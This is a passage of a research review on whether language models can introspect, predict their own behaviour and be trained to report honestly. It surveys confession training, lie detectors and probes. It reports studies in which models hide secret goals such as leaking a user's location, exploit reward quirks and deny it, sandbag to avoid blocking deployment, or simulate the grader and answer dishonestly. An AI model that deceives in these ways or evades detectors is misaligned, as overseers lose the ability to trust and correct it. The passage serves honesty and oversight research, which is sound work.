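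Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. However, the outsiders hadn't trained on any records of the model they stood in for, so they had much less information about it than the outsider in Binder's test. A doctor who always weighs cholesterol heavily will tend to mention it when she explains a diagnosis, even if she never examines her own reasoning. Her explanation predicts her next diagnosis better than a colleague's would because the same habit shapes her explanations and her diagnoses.

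In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation gave a preference for not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider equal information. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Each such experiment lets researchers ask the model a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change what it did.

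Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen, and then did the same with questions about Llama. In both cases, the other model answered new questions as well as the model they were about. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that the same two models had an advantage on questions about themselves when the questions concerned hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile. Or a model may have to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before private information can help, and this takes longer when the questions are so varied.

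### Inserting a concept

Researchers can test a model's access to its own states without outsiders by changing a state and seeing whether the model's reports change too. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

1. Record the model's activations when it reads a request such as "Tell me about dust."
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
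3. Tell the model that researchers may insert thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Add the dust pattern to its activations while it answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before writing the word for it, and then named the thought correctly. A model that wrote the word first could have inferred the insertion from its own reply.

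Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the inserted pattern in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer of the network and the best strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. Lindsey also inserted patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". It kept answering "no", so the patterns hadn't just made it more agreeable. In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

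In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from just before the word, it accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the earlier internal state. The second answer was also wrong, because the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

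These models are now more than a year old, and later work suggests that asking models directly understates what they can detect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although its activations contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with very few extra false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa used a little training to get models to detect up to 95.5 percent of insertions and to name 71.2 percent of concepts that weren't in the training.

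Lindsey's trials don't establish whether the models detect a change to their activations or only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the two are true on exactly the same occasions in those trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported inserted thoughts in these trials too. When the models could also answer "the prompt was manipulated", Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

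Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations. A general alarm could explain why Opus 4.1 said "yes", but not how it named dust. The inserted pattern could explain that by pushing the model towards the word "dust". The model would then pass Lindsey's test without recognising that it had a thought about dust. Lederman and Mahowald's experiments on open models fit this account, since the models often detected that something was wrong and then made up what it was.

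Models might also show access by changing their states on request. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and the aquarium pattern was stronger than when he told them not to think about them. But the prompt mentions aquariums, so the model doesn't need to find anything out about itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that didn't name the target state. Models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 rounds and maximise a score. They weren't told that the score measured something like how positive their activations looked. On neutral sentences from film reviews, the activations became more positive over the rounds, but this happened even when the score was random. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models.

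### Reading off a belief

An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and co-authors is more relevant to the paradoxes. They gave a model prompts that contradicted something it knew, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. They used the model's activations to measure how strongly it represented each answer, and sorted the results into three levels. The model was then shown some examples and asked to predict the level for new cases. They took success at this as a sign that models can introspect on their beliefs.

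Singh and colleagues repeated the task with simple classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form they have before the network processes them. For the answer that the model remembered, the classifiers were right 50 percent of the time with Llama-3-70B and 57 percent with Gemma-3-27B, compared with 46 and 48 percent for the models themselves. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how well known the places are, and that models retain facts better when they have encountered them often. The models therefore didn't need to consult their own states, though this doesn't prove that they ignored them.

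### Predicting one's own tendencies

Developers also want to know what a model would do in situations they can't test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured nine models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, on nine tests of behaviors such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. In the sycophancy test, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school subject when the user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

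| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, when it predicts "capable AI agents in general" |
| Its own record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, from an outside analyst with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, when it predicts "capable AI agents in general" |

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, may just have been better at reading records, but the models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. When shown the test questions, a model made predictions that fitted its own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than other models' behaviour (0.25). The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which doesn't require asking any model for a prediction.

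On some of the tests, the models may have predicted themselves poorly because they all behaved nearly alike, which left little distinctive for each to know about itself. But on the tests of whether a model follows company policy while working as an agent, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to about 97 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Self-prediction was poor there too, although forecasting a long interaction from its opening is hard for anyone.

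Models' predictions about themselves differed from their predictions about AI agents in general in one consistent way. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Larger models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behavior. A model's assurance that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence, and slightly biased in the model's favor.

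### What counts as introspection

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can correctly infer from the tame wording of its own reply that its temperature is low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the wording, which in turn affected the report.

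Song and co-authors objected that anyone could infer the temperature from the model's text. As Aoki and colleagues recount, models asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and models asked for a "factual" one reported a low temperature. Another model that read the text guessed just as well. Song and co-authors require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Lindsey excludes the temperature case for a related reason, which is that the model gets the information through its own visible output.

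For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues also require that a system represent its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size would detect insertions reliably, and its reports would have an internal cause, but it wouldn't represent its state in this way.

The paradoxes require less than Song's standard, because positive introspection doesn't depend on how Ann finds out what she believes. Song's standard is more relevant to users. If an outsider can report a model's beliefs as accurately as the model can, a user may as well ask the outsider, who has less reason to flatter the model.

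### Why the results diverge

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a fact about one reply, such as whether a hint changed it, is represented in the computation that produces the reply. No single computation represents how often a model gives in to users across thousands of conversations. A person would have to remember past cases to know how often they do something, but a model normally has no memory of its other conversations.

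How much a model can know about its own beliefs may depend on what a belief is. If a belief is the answer a model gives consistently across related questions, as Ren and colleagues propose, then it is a tendency, and models seem to know little about their tendencies. If a belief is a pattern in the activations at one moment, the model has a better chance of detecting it.

A correct report may also come from a stored fact. Claude can describe itself as a transformer because it learned this in training, much as Ann knows her blood group from a card. Stored facts go out of date when the model changes. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour.

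In other conditions, a model's reports follow changes in its behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. All the training examples described the model as it was before this training. They also kept its behaviour close to the original, though it still drifted somewhat. When the old description and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's reports matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments of users and 63 percent for refusals. When they did not restrain its behaviour, the reports fitted the original model better.

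Guo and colleagues then taught a model answers to questions about things that don't exist, without giving it any examples of how to explain those answers. The model correctly reported the effect of a hint on 90.5 percent of the questions. A stored description can't explain this result, because the training didn't include one.

The model may instead recompute what it would answer without the hint and report the result. Guo and colleagues found some support for this when they altered activations at many points in the network. Alterations that shifted the answer tended to shift the report in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, so the report seems to reuse the computation behind the answer. Singh and colleagues note that Binder's positive result could also come from a model that simulates itself.

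Simulation can give a model an advantage over outsiders, who don't run quite the same computation. But it fails for "This system does not believe this sentence", as does Ann's habit of answering questions about her beliefs by considering the facts. A model that relied only on simulation could therefore satisfy positive introspection for sentences about trains and capitals but fail it for the self-referential sentences used in the proofs.

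### An experiment that could decide

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report simple internal signals, leaves open whether they have privileged access, and proposes training a different model on the same reports to find out. Because resemblance matters so much, the best outsider would be a near copy. One could proceed as follows:

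1. Make two copies of a model and train both to report what the original believes.
2. Change some of one copy's beliefs by further training, without asking it to report any of them.
3. Give the unchanged copy a large sample of the changed copy's new answers.
4. Ask both what the changed copy believes about matters outside the sample.

If the reports rest on stored facts, the changed copy will describe its old beliefs. If resemblance and good records are enough, the unchanged copy will describe the changed copy's beliefs as well as the changed copy does. If the changed copy does clearly better, it has access that the unchanged copy lacks. Guo and colleagues ran something close to this test. Their comparison model had the same training in explanation but none on the nonsense questions, and it predicted the changed model's answers only at chance. But it hadn't seen any of the new answers, so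 it had less information than the changed model.

Even if the changed copy won, it could be either monitoring its beliefs or simulating its answers. Singh and colleagues argue that telling which requires evidence from inside the network. One could look for a part whose removal spoils the model's reports about its beliefs but leaves the beliefs intact. If the model only simulates its answers, removing anything that spoils the reports should generally damage the answers too. *Interventional Training* may offer a place to start, because in its trained models the components that detect inserted concepts also help to report signals that arise naturally.

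## Can training make reports match beliefs?

A system that knows its own beliefs perfectly might still not report them. The usual remedy is to train it to do so, but trainers can reward only what they observe, and they normally can't observe what a model believes. This limit has nothing to do with self-reference, so it applies even to simple questions, such as whether a piece of code works.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a theorem about it.

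### Two agents with the same training record

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether programs work, and an engineer marks its answers. During training she sees only programs she can judge correctly, so all her marks are right. This training could produce an agent that reports what it believes about the program. It could also produce what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the engineer would give.

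| Program | Does it work? | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and correct (training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious error (training) | No | No | No | No |
| Very subtle error (after training) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both agents get full marks in training. On the third program, the simulator answers that the program works while believing that it doesn't, so the simulator is dishonest.

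In the formal model, an agent is a rule that takes a description of the circumstances, such as "the wind gauge has jammed", and returns a policy for answering questions. An agent is robustly capable over a range of circumstances if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm, and the reward can depend only on what the developers observe. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

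- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- That guess is always right in training but wrong in some circumstances outside it.
- The training strategy is indifferent. As far as the developers know, it may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training.

Training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In the proof, the same policies are best throughout training whether the goal is to give the true answer or to match the evaluator. An agent that pursues the second goal answers dishonestly once the evaluator starts making mistakes.

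The result depends mostly on the third assumption, that training may produce any agent with a perfect record. If one such agent is dishonest, it follows directly that training may produce a dishonest agent. The result is still useful to developers because it shows that a perfect record in training doesn't establish honesty. But it includes no probabilities, so honest agents might be far more likely than simulators.

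Friedl and colleagues also prove the stronger result that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. If the engineer had marked the third program in training, for example, the honest agent would have lost a mark and the simulator wouldn't have. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them. This second theorem assumes that answers affect only the reward. It therefore doesn't cover forecasts that change events, where even accurate marking can favour dishonesty.

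The theorems do not rule out every way of training an agent to be honest. If the evaluator were right in all circumstances, an agent would do best by reporting its beliefs honestly, even if some were false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who earns a reward for each call that an infallible video system confirms. He does best by calling whatever he thinks most likely, given what his linesmen report. Developers might also have reason to think that their algorithm favours honest agents, or they might base the reward on the model's internal states as well as its answers.

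Answers about the model's own beliefs are harder to evaluate. The engineer can test a program by running it, but she has no comparable way to check the report "I believe that this program works".

### Rewarding a confession

Training can favour honesty by rewarding it separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admissions in it don't lower the reward for the answer.

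On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations that it failed to confess was higher.

A model could also fool the judge that scores its confessions, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to a high score. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance. The trick scores higher on average. In its confession, though, the model can point to the trick, and the judge can easily check that it's there. If a denial would also fool the judge half the time, confessing scores higher on average as long as the judge accepts an honest confession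 more than half the time. Barak and colleagues are therefore denying that this kind of training is indifferent in the theorem's sense.

One experiment provides some evidence that training can make a model's reports more honest. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and a weak judge that counted badly scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge got worse at spotting violations in the answers, but the model came to confess to nearly 100 percent of them.

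This is encouraging for reports about conduct. A judge can count the words again once a confession has drawn attention to them, but it can't use the transcript to check a belief in the same way. Only one test came close to covering reports of an inner state. It checked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and the confessions seemed to get worse with training. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment.

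On most of the other tests, training made the model more likely to link its misbehaviour to an instruction it had broken and less likely to report being unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened. This improvement may come from more careful checking rather than greater honesty.

A model might also learn to be honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late training checkpoint after giving each different beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one condition, the checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other they believed the reverse. The late checkpoint's rate of breaking promises dropped sharply, to 9 percent, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's behaviour hardly changed.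 Simulators of this general kind therefore seem to occur in practice.

### Practising on small mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to teach honesty with much simpler material. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each used twice, once with the model answering correctly and then confirming that its answer was true, and once with it answering falsely and then admitting that its answer was false.

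They tested the model on long tasks in which its instructions included a secret goal and an order not to reveal it. For example, while planning a user's day trip, it had to send the user's location to an outside address. When they asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no secret goal, it falsely claimed one at most 1 percent of the time. By asking further questions, they recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. However, the model could read these goals in its instructions, so it needed little knowledge of itself to report them.

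One variation tested whether the training has to match the truth or the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to correctly call those answers false. Much of it came back when they instead trained the model to call them true, which is inaccurate but fits what it apparently believed. This is a problem for trainers, because they can usually look up the truth more easily than they can find out what the model believes.

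The method also has a serious drawback, because it trains the model to give false answers. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a model trained by the original method got 43 percent of factual questions wrong, though GPT-4.1 had earlier answered all of them correctly. They tried to avoid this by training the model to admit mistakes that it already made. The error rate was then only 11 percent, close to the untrained model's 9 percent on a second attempt, but the honesty hardly carried over to new situations. In one test, they instructed the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on its own mistakes admitted to wrong answers only 5 percentage points more often than it disowned right ones, compared with 48 points for a model trained on errors it would never have made.

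Chaurasia and colleagues got nearly the same results with mistakes that the model made rarely as with mistakes that it made most of the time. This counts against the obvious explanation that the model believes its own mistakes, so that training it to "admit" them isn't training in honesty. The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about belief, and nobody has yet explained the difference. Both studies trained only GPT-4.1, and the follow-up relied mostly on single training runs.

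In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward system and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to review the model's answers candidly, and switched them on only after the model had answered. The reviews correctly identified 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3 percent of the others. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted exploiting the quirks. An ordinary Llama that reviewed the same answers identified 46.1 percent of the exploits, but it had never learned about the quirks, so the comparison doesn't establish privileged access.

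Dietz and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that they write training examples without knowing what the model was actually thinking. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) partly avoids this problem by training one set of extra weights on many models that researchers had given unusual behaviours, so the researchers know what each model ought to report. But a model can have a behaviour without believing that it does.

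### Establishing what a model believes

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. A model trained to call the sky green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may produce the words automatically. Researchers have to find out which of these is true before they can score the model's honesty or use it to test a lie detector.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked at seven families of models that others had trained for research on lie detection or on auditing models for hidden behaviour, and found limited evidence that those models held the beliefs they were meant to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own. Some of these, for instance, believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues checked for the belief in two ways:

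- They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief.
- For some of the models, they also set new tasks that called on the belief indirectly. A French translation of "I went to the bakery", for example, needs a different ending if the speaker is a woman.

On the indirect tasks, the models with a belief about gender acted on it 60 percent of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent when built on Qwen 3.6. These results are better than those of earlier test models, but they still leave doubt about any particular answer.

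The procedure is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that some method can expose, which may leave out the most worrying ones.

Even on these lies, most detectors did badly. The table shows the average of how often a detector caught lies and how often it cleared honest answers, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first column covers lies that models were prompted to tell, and the second covers lies that came from training.

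| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations during the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

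Taking confessions at face value is also risky. Cooney and colleagues asked models about four traits they hadn't been trained to have, such as making up citations or promoting themselves over rival models. Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the 40 questions about each trait, while two Qwen models confessed on 0 to 2.5 percent. Some of these confessions may be true, since a model may invent citations without being trained to. But Llama also claimed to have a hidden objective. Many test models are built on Llama-3.3-70B, so when one of them confesses, researchers need to know how often the original model confesses to the same thing.

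### Lies told in character

When a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, whether it is lying depends on whose belief counts, the character's or that of the assistant the model normally plays. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues use the assistant's belief, which they define, as in Ren and colleagues' test, as the answer the assistant gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They check consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Anything that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, whichever character says it.

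Researchers had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, then tested earlier probes on the answers. A probe scores 1 if it ranks every true answer as more truthful than every false one, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. On Llama-3.3-70B, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers all followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones a prompt that described a character, so a probe could score well just by recognising the prompt.

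When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the "did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it tended to rank the lies as more truthful. One other probe's score stayed at 0.90.

One problem is that many probes respond to whether the model obeyed its instructions. In another test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but uses the required brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such pairs. A new probe, whose training included instructions to answer wrongly, got every pair right and scored 0.98 on the role-play answers under either kind of prompt. Other confusions probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the tests for obedience and two similar confusions,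 but scored only 0.17 on role-play with the shared prompt.

These scores count as failures only under the chosen definition. If a model playing a character believes what the character believes, a probe that labels the flat-earther's claims as true is working properly.

The tests also can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects belief. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so the model's beliefs about them are always true and both probes get the same score, just as the two agents in the coding example got the same marks. Telling the probes apart requires cases where the model is sincerely wrong, like the hard questions that Li and colleagues used with GPT-4.1.

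### Would a measure of belief weaken the theorem?

With a perfectly reliable measure of the model's beliefs, the developers in the coding example could reward the model for reporting what it believes about a program, without knowing whether the program works. If they included the program with the subtle error in training, the simulator would lose reward for saying that the program works while believing that it is broken. The honest agent wouldn't lose reward, so training would favor it. This is possible because the reward would no longer depend only on the evaluator's opinion of the code. The developers could reward accurate reports about the model's own beliefs in the same way. The theorem would still be true, but its assumptions wouldn't hold for this kind of training.

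Using an imperfect measure of a model's beliefs to judge its reports recreates the same problem, because the measure is now the evaluator. If the measure is right throughout training but wrong elsewhere, training may produce a model that reports whatever the measure would show. If it makes predictable mistakes during training, as a probe that responds to obedience does, the reward favours dishonest reports. Training could even change the model's activations so that the measure agrees with what the model says. Cooney and colleagues didn't test their detectors against models trained to evade them.

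An imperfect measure could still help if it tended to be right where the human evaluator was wrong, because only those cases expose the simulator. Developers could also keep the measure out of the reward and use it only to check finished models, so that training wouldn't reward a model for fooling it. This works only if they don't keep retraining until a model passes, since that would make the check part of training. With present detectors, passing would be weak evidence of honesty, because the best one that doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning scores only 0.65 on trained lies.
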